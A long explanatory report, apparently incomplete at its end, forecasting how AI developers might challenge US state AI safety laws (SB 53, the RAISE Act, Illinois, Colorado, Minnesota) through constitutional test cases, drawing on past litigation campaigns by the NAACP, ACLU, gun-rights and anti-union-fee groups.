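# How AI companies might shape US constitutional law through strategic litigation: a forecast

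## Constitutional test cases and the AI laws they could affect

Strategic litigation means bringing, joining or defending a lawsuit for the legal rule it may produce, as well as for the outcome between the parties. It usually relies on a test case, a suit whose backers choose the facts, plaintiff and court to present the legal question in a form that favours them. Civil rights organisations made the method famous in the United States, and businesses have used it too. Around the start of 2026, AI companies began using it against state laws that regulate them.

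This section focuses on US law because American judges can strike down statutes, the First Amendment protects companies' speech, and most leading AI developers are based in the US. The country has no general federal statute on AI safety. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Congress has stalled while state legislatures pass more and more bills, so the rules that companies could challenge are mostly state rules.

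### From complaint to precedent

A hypothetical developer in early 2027 has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million the year before. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, therefore requires it to publish summaries of its assessments of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The company believes the state is forcing it to speak and wants a court to block the requirement.

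Federal courts decide only real disputes, so the company must first show standing: a concrete injury that the defendant causes and a judgment would remedy. It sues the state's attorney general, because states are immune from most suits in federal court but the officials who enforce their laws are not. The company can sue before breaking the law, since the threat of a penalty can count as the injury in a pre-enforcement suit. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the plaintiff must show that it intends to do something the Constitution arguably protects, that the statute forbids it, and that there is a credible threat of enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which should be enough of a threat. A start-up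 below the revenue threshold would struggle to bring the same claim, because this duty does not apply to it.

The company must also decide how much of the law to challenge. A facial challenge is a claim that the law is invalid in general, while an as-applied challenge attacks only one application of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a facial challenge on free speech grounds succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That test is hard to meet against the whole RAISE Act, because its required report also covers details such as the developer's web address, the model's release date and the languages it supports. A developer with a strong objection to one duty would probably do better to challenge only that duty and accept a smaller win.

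Much then depends on how demanding a test the court applies, known as the level of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without reaching further than necessary; the version for commercial speech is the Central Hudson test. Under rational basis review, the default for ordinary economic regulation, a court upholds a law if a legislature could reasonably have thought it would serve a legitimate end, and nearly all laws pass.

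Courts apply a lenient test, Zauderer review, to laws that require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, observe that most disclosure laws survive Zauderer review, and that the same requirement can be much more or less likely to survive depending on how a judge classifies it. So the imagined developer will argue that a summary of catastrophic risk is an opinion on a contested subject, and New York will answer that it is product information.

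A full trial can take years, and the company will not want to publish in the meantime, so it asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement while the case goes on. The judge weighs the company's likelihood of success, the irreparable harm it would suffer without the order, the balance of hardship, and the public interest. In speech cases, a company that is likely to succeed usually satisfies the other factors too, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges generally cannot make such an order broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The company's competitors would still have to publish, unless they had also sued or belonged to an association that had.

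A court that refuses to suspend a law may still find it invalid later. In March 2026, a federal judge declined a request from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to suspend California's training-data law. But he added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

Either side can appeal an injunction ruling immediately. This appeal would go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, whose published decisions bind federal trial judges only in those states. The five states whose laws matter most here are in five different circuits: California in the Ninth, New York in the Second, Illinois in the Seventh, Colorado in the Tenth and Minnesota in the Eighth. Courts could therefore easily rule differently on similar statutes. A repeat player, meaning a party that often litigates the same kind of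 issue and can accept a worse result in one case to get a better long-run rule, also has some choice about where to sue first.

If the Second Circuit upheld New York's duty and the Ninth Circuit struck down California's almost identical one, the result would be a circuit split, which is one of the strongest reasons for the Supreme Court to take a case. The Court chooses most of its cases by granting certiorari, which requires the votes of four of the nine justices. It receives several thousand petitions a year and hears around sixty cases. It sometimes asks for the Justice Department's view even when the federal government is not a party, which matters when the administration has taken a side on state AI laws.

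If the justices decide the constitutional question, the reasoning behind their result becomes precedent that every court in the country has to follow. But they may not decide it. Florida and Texas passed laws on social media moderation in 2021, and the trade association NetChoice helped take both to the Supreme Court. In *Moody* (2024), the Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not analysed the facial claims properly.

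### Why a ruling outlasts a lobbying win

The same developer could have spent its money on lobbyists in Albany. Lobbying is often quicker than litigation, but its results are easier to reverse. California's governor gave the industry a victory in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but he signed another, SB 53, a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law.

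A legislature cannot repeal a court's holding that the First Amendment forbids a particular duty. It can redraft the duty to comply with the holding or wait for the Supreme Court to overrule the holding. The only other option is a constitutional amendment, which in practice requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

Some constitutional rulings are less durable because Congress can undo their effect. Courts infer limits on state regulation of interstate trade from Congress's power over commerce, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. If judges strike down a state law under this doctrine, Congress can later authorise it. Congress can also undo a finding of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, by changing the federal law. Developers who want a rule that no later Congress can undo therefore have reason to prefer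 speech claims.

A ruling on one law can also affect others. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra* concerned notices in crisis pregnancy centres, and Sokhansanj and Arnold trace its influence on cases about warnings of cancer risk from chemicals. The AI statutes are much more alike than the laws in those cases. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law each require a developer's safety framework to cover the same ten topics, in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three as a de facto national compliance standard. A holding against the framework duty in one state would immediately cast doubt on the other two laws, while a holding in its favour would help to protect all three. A badly drafted law is therefore a risk to other states, because a precedent against it can make better statutes harder to defend.

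A state can sometimes avoid a ruling by replacing the challenged law. xAI sued over Colorado's AI discrimination law in April 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, and in May the legislature's replacement became law. That outcome is enough for a company that only wanted to be free of the old duties, but not for a litigant who wanted a precedent, because courts do not normally rule on a statute that no longer exists.

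### What the laws require

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are frontier safety laws, which place safety, reporting or disclosure duties on developers of the most capable models. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

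California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Other reports go to the state and are not made public. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

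SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. A severability clause keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part, so a challenger who overturns the transparency report requirement would still have to file incident reports.

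New York's legislature first passed a bill rather different from California's law. Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that it would be amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned it with California's law to address her complaint that it lacked specificity. New York's law still differs in requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement that names its major owners, and must pay towards the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by rule.

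Illinois went further by becoming the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted material and may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline, filing requirement and $3 million ceiling for repeat violations as New York.

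The three laws also differ in territorial reach, which matters for interstate commerce claims. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act sets a threshold for in-state activity (DLA Piper, 2026).

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and approximate size, how the data serves the system's purpose, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The requirement applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces.

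Colorado replaced its first AI law, SB 24-205, before it took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), SB 24-205 covered high-risk systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It required risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement as the result of several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and companies that feared the cost.

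The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires notices, records and review, but the sections that set out these duties contain no general duty of care against discrimination. Developers must tell the businesses that use their tools what the tools are for, what kinds of data they were trained on and where they fail. Those businesses must notify people that an automated system will influence a decision about them. After an adverse outcome, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person may correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable.

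Unlike the other laws, Minnesota's HF 1606 bans a product feature instead of requiring disclosure. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology* reports that from 1 August 2026, anyone who controls a website, app or other service must not let users "nudify" images or videos with it, and that a person depicted in such an image can sue. Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Nudification technology*, note an exception for software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from a human who directs the result. The governor signed the law on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Minnesota signed Act prohibiting access to nudification technology* (2026). The law has since drawn a constitutional challenge.

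The table shows each law's status in December 2026 under its enacted terms. The Colorado dates come from Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026).

| Law | Signed | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | September 2024 | In effect since 1 January 2026; xAI's appeal was pending in June | Sokhansanj and Arnold |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Goodwin |
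| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Never took effect; SB 26-189 replaced it | Taft |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mayer Brown |
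| Minnesota HF 1606 | 7 May 2026 | Effective date was 1 August 2026; under challenge | Minnesota House of Representatives |

### Who litigates, and for what

Developers still appear in court mostly as defendants, often in suits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes their newer role as plaintiffs with constitutional claims. Their aims differ. xAI has sued states, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was among those whose concerns shaped the Illinois bill. The Daily Herald reports that the resulting amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. A company that already publishes a safety framework may lose little under a law that makes its rivals publish one too, and may care more about getting a single national standard than about avoiding standards altogether.

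Trade associations such as NetChoice can sue on behalf of members who would have standing themselves. An injunction for the association can protect all its members, and no single company has to be a named plaintiff in a case against a child safety or disaster prevention law. Associations are also likely to sue repeatedly, because they will face bills in other states too.

An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". The administration says it wants Congress to pass a light national standard that would displace state laws, though ABC News reports that the White House promised to spare those that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The Department's first target was Colorado, where it joined xAI's lawsuit.

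State attorneys general defend the statutes, and under the three frontier safety laws only they can sue for the main penalties. They want the laws upheld, preferably under a lenient test that would also apply to their legislature's later laws. They also have some control over timing, because an attorney general who brings an enforcement action chooses the defendant and the facts, and the company must then raise its constitutional objections as a defence.

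Public-interest groups often try to shape AI laws before they are passed. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official bill analysis, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources of SB 53. Such groups want safety duties to survive, but they cannot sue to enforce the New York or Illinois acts, which both rule out a private right of action. In court, they usually file friend-of-the-court briefs.

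Civil liberties organisations' positions are harder to predict. Some criticised the president's attempt to restrain the states, but many also defend a broad reading of free speech that developers can use in their own arguments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed NetChoice against Florida and Texas.

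## How past rights campaigns ordered their cases

States, trade associations and the larger developers all expect to argue about AI laws more than once, which makes them what Marc Galanter's classic paper *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (1974) calls "repeat players". Galanter contrasted repeat players, such as insurers, with "one-shotters", such as a person hurt in a car crash. A one-shotter goes to court once, has a lot at stake and will usually take a good offer of money. A repeat player has little riding on any single case, so it can "play for rules" by settling the cases in which it expects a bad precedent and fighting or appealing the ones likely to produce a good one. Settlements set no precedent, so the precedents that courts do set lean towards the repeat player's side, even if every judge is impartial.

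Galanter cites a study of car manufacturers whose dealers had gained a federal right to sue them for bad faith. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, to get guidance for its future dealings. It could also settle with any dealer whose facts were strong. The federal government behaved similarly, taking about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

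Galanter called his argument speculative, and he did not think the choice of cases was the main influence on legal rules. But organisations that want a constitutional precedent have tried to do roughly what he described. The four campaigns below all won major victories, though in each the organisers had less control than the finished sequence of cases suggests.

### The NAACP and separate but equal

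The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) wanted to end segregation in education, but in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), a case about railway carriages, the Supreme Court had allowed states to separate the races as long as the facilities were equal. In 1930 a foundation pledged the NAACP $100,000. Robert Carter, who joined the NAACP's legal staff in the mid-1940s, wrote in a 1988 review of a history of the campaign that only about $20,000 of it arrived. The money paid for three months of work by Nathan Margold, a New York lawyer. According to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All*, Margold's 218-page report recommended moving from small cases about equal resources to a broad federal campaign based on the Fourteenth Amendment.

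Margold had proposed attacking segregated public schools. Charles Houston, who became the NAACP's chief counsel, started with law and graduate schools instead. Many segregating states had none for Black students, which violated *Plessy*'s requirement that separate facilities be equal. Carter writes that Houston also expected states to open their existing law schools to Black students rather than pay to build separate ones.

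In the first attempt, two lawyers in Durham, North Carolina, sued the state's university in 1933 with NAACP support, but the court dismissed the case. In *Murray v. Pearson* (1936), Maryland's highest court upheld an order that the University of Maryland admit a Black applicant to its law school, but the ruling was binding only in Maryland. The first Supreme Court victory came in December 1938 with *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada*. The Court held that a state that taught law to white students also had to provide a legal education for Black students within its borders.

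Missouri responded by turning a former cosmetology school into a law school. Lloyd Gaines disappeared in March 1939, so nobody could use his case to test whether the new school was equal. The NAACP's staff had worried that he was the wrong plaintiff.

The campaign got no further until June 1950, when the Supreme Court decided two cases on the same day. Texas had opened a separate law school after Heman Sweatt sued for admission to the University of Texas. In *Sweatt v. Painter*, the Court ordered the university to admit him, partly because the new school could not match the university's reputation or the influence of its graduates. The University of Oklahoma had already admitted George McLaurin but made him sit apart from white students. In *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents*, the Court held that this separation impaired his education. Neither decision overruled *Plessy*, but it was hard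 to see how any segregated school could satisfy the reasoning in both.

The NAACP decided in 1950 to stop asking for equal facilities and to attack segregation itself. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court unanimously held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional.

### The ACLU and sex discrimination

Women's rights lawyers faced rational basis review, the lenient standard that courts applied to laws that treated men and women differently. They had no equivalent of *Plessy* to overturn. The Supreme Court had let Michigan keep most women from working as bartenders in 1948, and in 1961 it let Florida leave women off juries unless they volunteered. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won a lower-court case against Alabama's exclusion of women from juries in 1966. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, wanted the Court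 to apply strict scrutiny, as it did to racial classifications.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg began with *Reed v. Reed* (1971). An Idaho statute required judges to prefer men over equally entitled women when appointing someone to manage a dead relative's estate. Sally Reed had lost out to her estranged husband under this rule after their teenage son died. *Raising the Bar* (Campbell 2002), a study of Ginsburg's papers, reports that the brief devoted only eight of its 67 pages to the argument that the statute failed the rational basis test. Most of the rest was an argument for strict scrutiny. The justices ruled for Reed on the rational basis argument, in what the University at Buffalo School of Law describes as a "small guarded step".

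The campaign came within one vote of its goal in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). Lieutenant Sharron Frontiero of the Air Force had to prove that her husband depended on her income before he could get benefits that servicemen's wives received automatically. She won eight to one, but only four justices adopted strict scrutiny. Three others thought the Court should wait while the states considered the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written sex equality into the Constitution.

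Ginsburg made a five-year plan to win the missing vote through challenges to Social Security rules, but a case brought by the ACLU's Florida affiliate disrupted it. The affiliate represented Mel Kahn, a widower who wanted a property tax exemption, worth about $15 a year, that Florida gave only to widows. ACLU affiliates were supposed to consult the national office before starting a test case, but the Florida lawyers did not, and the national office learned of *Kahn v. Shevin* only when the Supreme Court agreed to hear it. Ginsburg took the case on to limit the damage and lost in 1974, her only defeat in six Supreme Court arguments. The exemption was a poor example of a law that harmed women because it looked like help for people in hardship.

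A year later, all eight justices who took part in the planned case, *Weinberger v. Wiesenfeld*, ruled for Stephen Wiesenfeld. His wife, who had earned most of the family's income, had died giving birth to their son. Social Security paid a benefit to widows with a child to care for but would not pay it to him. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ginsburg, Ruth Bader (1933–)*, male plaintiffs were useful because the justices could readily see the money they had lost, and Ginsburg could then point to the insult to working wives. Ginsburg believed that enduring change "happens one step at a time" (Brandeis University, 2022).

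The Court finally adopted a new standard, intermediate scrutiny, in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a challenge to an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Ginsburg never obtained strict scrutiny. *Craig* was another lawyer's case, though she supported the challengers with a friend-of-the-court brief. Curtis Craig turned 21 before the Court ruled, which ended his own claim, and the suit survived only because a beer seller was also a plaintiff.

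A defendant can also end a promising case by withdrawing the order or law being challenged. The Air Force ordered Captain Susan Struck discharged because she was pregnant and would not have an abortion. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear Ginsburg's appeal for her, the Air Force let Struck stay, and the justices never ruled. Colorado similarly ended xAI's challenge to its first AI law by replacing the statute.

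### Gun owners and rival suits

*District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) is the best-documented attempt to build a test case from scratch, because one of its lawyers wrote an account of it. *Anatomy of a Lawsuit* (Levy, 2008) recounts how Robert Levy and two other lawyers, none of whom had argued before the Supreme Court, challenged Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban. Levy worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and paid most of the costs. The Supreme Court had last dealt with the Second Amendment in *United States v. Miller* (1939), and nearly every federal appeals court had read that decision to mean that the amendment protected gun ownership only in connection with a militia.

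Levy's team decided the time had come to bring a Second Amendment case because several prominent liberal scholars had accepted that the amendment protects an individual right to bear arms. The Fifth Circuit had said the same in 2001, and the Justice Department had also adopted that view.

The team looked at dozens of possible plaintiffs and chose three men and three women, of different ages and races, with clean records and good reasons to fear for their safety. They sued in Washington, which had the strictest gun law of any major city. Because the city is not part of a state, the lawyers could avoid the question of whether the Second Amendment binds states. The federal appeals court there had not yet taken a position, and a win would create the circuit split they needed to reach the Supreme Court. They asked only for the right to keep a working gun at home and raised no other constitutional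 claim.

The National Rifle Association (NRA) thought this was a mistake. In August 2002, two lawyers with NRA ties urged the team not to file, or at least to build in a "trap door" that would let the Supreme Court avoid the main question, according to the team's account in ABA Journal's *A Shot at the Second Amendment* (2007). They feared the justices would reject an individual right. Levy's team sued anyway in February 2003. Seven weeks later, the NRA sponsored its own suit, *Seegars v. Ashcroft*, and asked the judge to merge the two, but he refused.

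The NRA's suit contained several extra legal theories and named the US attorney general as a defendant. Its lawyer, Stephen Halbrook, included the extra theories because his clients wanted to win on whatever ground worked. He named the attorney general because an order against the city's police would do little if federal officials could still enforce the ban. But the Justice Department objected that the plaintiffs had no standing, and the appeals court agreed. The same doctrine then eliminated five of Levy's six carefully chosen plaintiffs.

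Dick Heller's claim survived because he had applied to register a handgun and the city had turned him down. An acquaintance had persuaded him to apply seven months before the suit, and Levy's team learned of it afterwards.

The NRA also pressed Congress to repeal the handgun ban. Levy's side spent considerable time stopping a repeal bill, because it would have ended the case before it set a precedent. In June 2008 the Court ruled 5–4 for Heller.

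The next question was whether the new right also applied to states and cities. NRA-ILA (2009), the association's lobbying arm, reported that the Second and Seventh Circuits had said no, the Ninth had said yes, and several groups of plaintiffs were competing to have the Supreme Court hear their cases. The justices chose a suit led by one of Levy's colleagues, and in *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010) they applied the right to the states. The campaign then stalled for twelve years. The next major decision, *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), came after three new justices had joined the Court. It struck down New York's limits on carrying handguns in public and required judges to uphold gun laws only if they fit the country's historical tradition.

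In *Bruen*, the Court did not say how closely a modern law had to match an old one. That question returned to the Court in a case no gun-rights group would have picked. Zackey Rahimi was under a restraining order for domestic violence and was a suspect in at least five shootings. When prosecutors charged him with possessing a gun, his public defender invoked the Second Amendment, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*. The Daily Signal, which sympathises with the gun-rights movement, called the case the "antithesis" of the earlier ones. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court upheld the federal law he was charged under, 8–1, and relaxed the historical test.

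### Public-sector union fees

The National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, created in 1968, brought a First Amendment case against union fees early and lost. In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed public-sector unions to charge non-members for the cost of bargaining, but not for political activity. The Court unanimously reaffirmed that rule in 2009, as *Judging Janus* notes. Its publisher, Capital & Main, is partly funded by a teachers' union.

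*Knox v. SEIU* (2012) concerned a special charge that a union had imposed to pay for a political campaign. Justice Samuel Alito could have decided the case on the procedure the union had used, but his majority opinion also questioned the basis for compulsory fees in general. The Century Foundation's *Legal Arguments Janus v. AFSCME Explained* treats this as an invitation to bring new challenges. Two years later, lawyers from the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation won *Harris v. Quinn* on behalf of home-care workers in Illinois. Alito wrote that these workers were not full public employees, so the Court could strike down their fees without overruling *Abood*.

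Another group, the Center for Individual Rights, brought the direct challenge in *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association*. According to *Janus and the Rise of Dark Money Justice*, an OnLabor opinion piece by critics of the campaign, the plaintiffs asked the lower courts to rule against them so that they could reach the Supreme Court sooner. The tactic made sense because only the Supreme Court could overrule *Abood*. The Court heard the case in January 2016, and a majority seemed ready to side with the plaintiffs. Justice Antonin Scalia died the next month, and the remaining justices split four to four, which left the fees in place and set no precedent.

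Another case raising the same question was already in the lower courts. Illinois's governor had sued over the fees, a judge found that he had no standing, and the court let Mark Janus, a state employee, take his place. In June 2018 the Court overruled *Abood* by five votes to four. Education Week (2018) reported that Neil Gorsuch, who had filled Scalia's seat, was effectively the deciding vote. Joseph's *Preliminary Janus Summary* points out that Justice Elena Kagan's dissent described *Knox* and *Harris* as steps in a "6-year campaign". The foundation's lawyers had by then been working on the issue for half a century.

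The two ways of counting give very different durations for most of the campaigns:

| Campaign | Obstacle | First and last Supreme Court rulings | Years between them | Years from the start of the organised effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP | *Plessy*'s separate but equal rule | *Gaines* (1938), *Brown* (1954) | 15 | 24, from the 1930 grant |
| ACLU | Rational basis review of sex classifications | *Reed* (1971), *Craig* (1976) | 5 | 10, from the Alabama jury case |
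| Gun rights | Militia reading of *Miller* | *Heller* (2008), *Bruen* (2022) | 14 | 19, from the *Heller* complaint |
| Union fees | *Abood* | *Knox* (2012), *Janus* (2018) | 6 | 50, from the foundation's creation |

### Sequencing rules and their exceptions

The campaigns tended to open with a law that was already vulnerable under existing doctrine. Missouri had no law school for Black students, Idaho could barely defend its preference for men as estate administrators, and the union in *Knox* had not given workers a proper chance to opt out of a special fee. A court can rule for the challenger in such a case without changing the doctrine. But the government may be able to comply without changing much, as Missouri did by opening a separate Black law school in a former cosmetology school. An AI developer following this rule would look for a disclosure duty that fails even the lenient Zauderer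 review. A win would remove that duty but leave the Zauderer test in place for later ones.

Narrow victories were most useful when the Court's reasoning went further than its result. *Sweatt* and *McLaurin* undermined *Plessy* in this way, and *Harris* undermined *Abood*. But a campaign can also stall after a partial win. Ginsburg's attempt to move straight to strict scrutiny in *Frontiero* fell one vote short, and sex discrimination law stopped at intermediate scrutiny. The gun movement had the opposite problem after *Bruen*, because every defendant charged with a gun offence could invoke its sweeping test. *United States v. Rahimi*, an essay published by the Virginia Law Review, cites an estimate that yearly Second Amendment challenges rose by 455% after *Bruen*. With that many cases, the movement had little chance of choosing which one the justices heard next.

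Sympathetic facts seem to help, though it is hard to say how much. Wiesenfeld won and Rahimi lost, but the law Wiesenfeld challenged was also much harder to defend. Michael Hardwick lost despite very sympathetic facts. A police officer entered his home in Atlanta in 1982 and arrested him for having sex with another man in his bedroom. Prosecutors did not pursue the charge, so Hardwick challenged Georgia's sodomy law in a civil suit. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986).

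That defeat stood for 17 years, until the Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). In the meantime, governments cited *Bowers* against gay litigants in disputes that had nothing to do with criminal charges, and advocates had to take their challenges to state courts, where they won several, including one in Georgia in 1998. Hardwick's lawyers had not badly misjudged the Court, since they lost by one vote and Justice Lewis Powell, who had cast the deciding vote in 1986, said after he retired that he had probably made a mistake.

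Levy considered the same danger before filing and decided that a loss would do his side little harm. Appeals courts covering 47 states had already rejected an individual right to own guns, and 44 states protected gun ownership under their own laws, which a defeat would have left in place. Developers who challenge the frontier safety laws have more to lose. No appeals court has yet ruled on the duty to publish a safety framework, and a Supreme Court decision upholding it would give every other state a model to copy.

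Waiting for more sympathetic justices is one precaution, and it worked for the opponents of union fees, but it depends on deaths and retirements that litigants can't control. In *Friedrichs*, the challengers apparently had a majority at oral argument but lost it weeks later when Justice Scalia died.

The rule that failed most often was to keep rival suits out. The ACLU could not control its own affiliate, and the NRA could not stop Levy. No organisation can tell a criminal defendant to drop his best argument for the good of the movement. The AI industry has the same weakness. A trade association may want its first major speech case to concern an overbroad reporting duty, but a developer facing a wrongful death suit over its chatbot will raise the First Amendment if it thinks that will help. The rule itself is also open to doubt, because the NRA saw *Heller* as a reckless rival suit and wanted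 to wait. If it had been able to stop the case, the movement's biggest victory would not have happened when it did.

### Planning, luck and missing defeats

Historians disagree about how much of a plan even the NAACP had. Mark Tushnet argued in *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education, 1925–1950* (1987) that, within its broad aim of fighting white supremacy, the organisation pursued "targets of opportunity". Sims (1989), in a review of the book, summarises the evidence. The lawyers ran suits over teachers' pay and school buildings alongside the university cases. They sued often in Maryland and Virginia partly because both states were easy to reach and Maryland was home to Thurgood Marshall, Houston's successor. Tushnet found almost nothing in the law that made 1950 a better year than 1945 for attacking segregation directly. Marshall had wanted to attack it directly all along,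 but waited until the NAACP would agree.

Carter, who was there, rejected this. He thought Tushnet had made the campaign look improvised by including the teachers' pay suits, which were never an attack on segregation, and by relying on letters when the staff had settled most questions in conversation. He called the strategy "cohesive" from Margold to Marshall because everyone wanted the same final ruling. Sims doubted that the two men disagreed that much, and he was probably right, since the NAACP had a clear goal but took the cases it could get.

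The more deliberate campaigns were much the same. The ACLU quotes its former director Aryeh Neier as saying that he never saw a litigation strategy "as clearly planned" as Ginsburg's. But *Kahn* was not part of her plan, and the case that set the standard, *Craig*, began outside it. *Heller* depended on a registration form that the legal team had not asked anyone to fill in. These campaigns are stronger evidence that it helps to have a clear goal and several cases in progress than that lawyers can control the order of their cases.

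The evidence for Galanter's theory also shows an outcome without establishing its cause. *The Two Motifs of “Why the Haves Come Out Ahead”*, a review of the research, finds broad support for the claim that repeat players do better in court. But most of the studies compare organisations with individuals, and organisations also have more money. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on the same literature, concludes that nobody has yet shown that repeat play itself is important to litigation. The theory would not clearly favour either side in the AI cases anyway, because a state attorney general is as much a repeat player as Google is.

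The choice of these four campaigns also creates survivorship bias, since they are famous because they won. Sims complained in 1989 that scholars wrote about victories and neglected defeats. For example, lawyers who wanted equal funding for rich and poor school districts lost in *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), which closed the federal courts to their main argument. Opponents of the death penalty won a ruling in 1972 that emptied death rows across the country, but thirty-five states then passed new death penalty laws, and the Court upheld several of them in 1976. Anyone who uses the durations in the table as base rates has to allow for campaigns that never finished.

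It can also take a long time to know which campaigns have failed. Sims most wanted someone to study the defeat in *Bowers*, which the Court overruled 14 years after he wrote. An observer in 2009 would also have counted the campaign against union fees as a failure.

Gerald Rosenberg raised a more basic objection in *The Hollow Hope* (1991), which is that winning in court may change little. He argued that judges depend on other institutions to carry out their decisions and can rarely produce social change alone. His main example is school desegregation. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The figure rose to around 90% by the early 1970s, after Congress authorised the government to sue segregated districts and cut off their federal money. Rosenberg's critics reply that *Brown* helped build the movement that pushed Congress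 to act, a claim that is hard to test with enrolment figures.

His argument applies less strongly to a company that wants a law stopped. *Brown* required thousands of hostile school boards to reorganise, whereas an injunction against a disclosure duty requires only that the attorney general not seek penalties, and the developer can stop publishing the same day. *Janus* is the closest parallel among the four campaigns, since it ended the compulsory fees almost at once. Even so, many unions persuaded workers to stay and pay as members. The American Bar Association's *Impact of Janus on the Labor Movement* counted close to 200 follow-up lawsuits against unions, none of which had succeeded.

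## How businesses have fought regulation with constitutional claims

Southern cotton mill owners arranged a constitutional test case in 1917, thirteen years before the NAACP received the grant that paid for Margold's report. They won within a year. Later business campaigns have also tended to win early, and a few changed constitutional law for decades, but higher courts have undone much of what they won.

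### The mill owners and child labour

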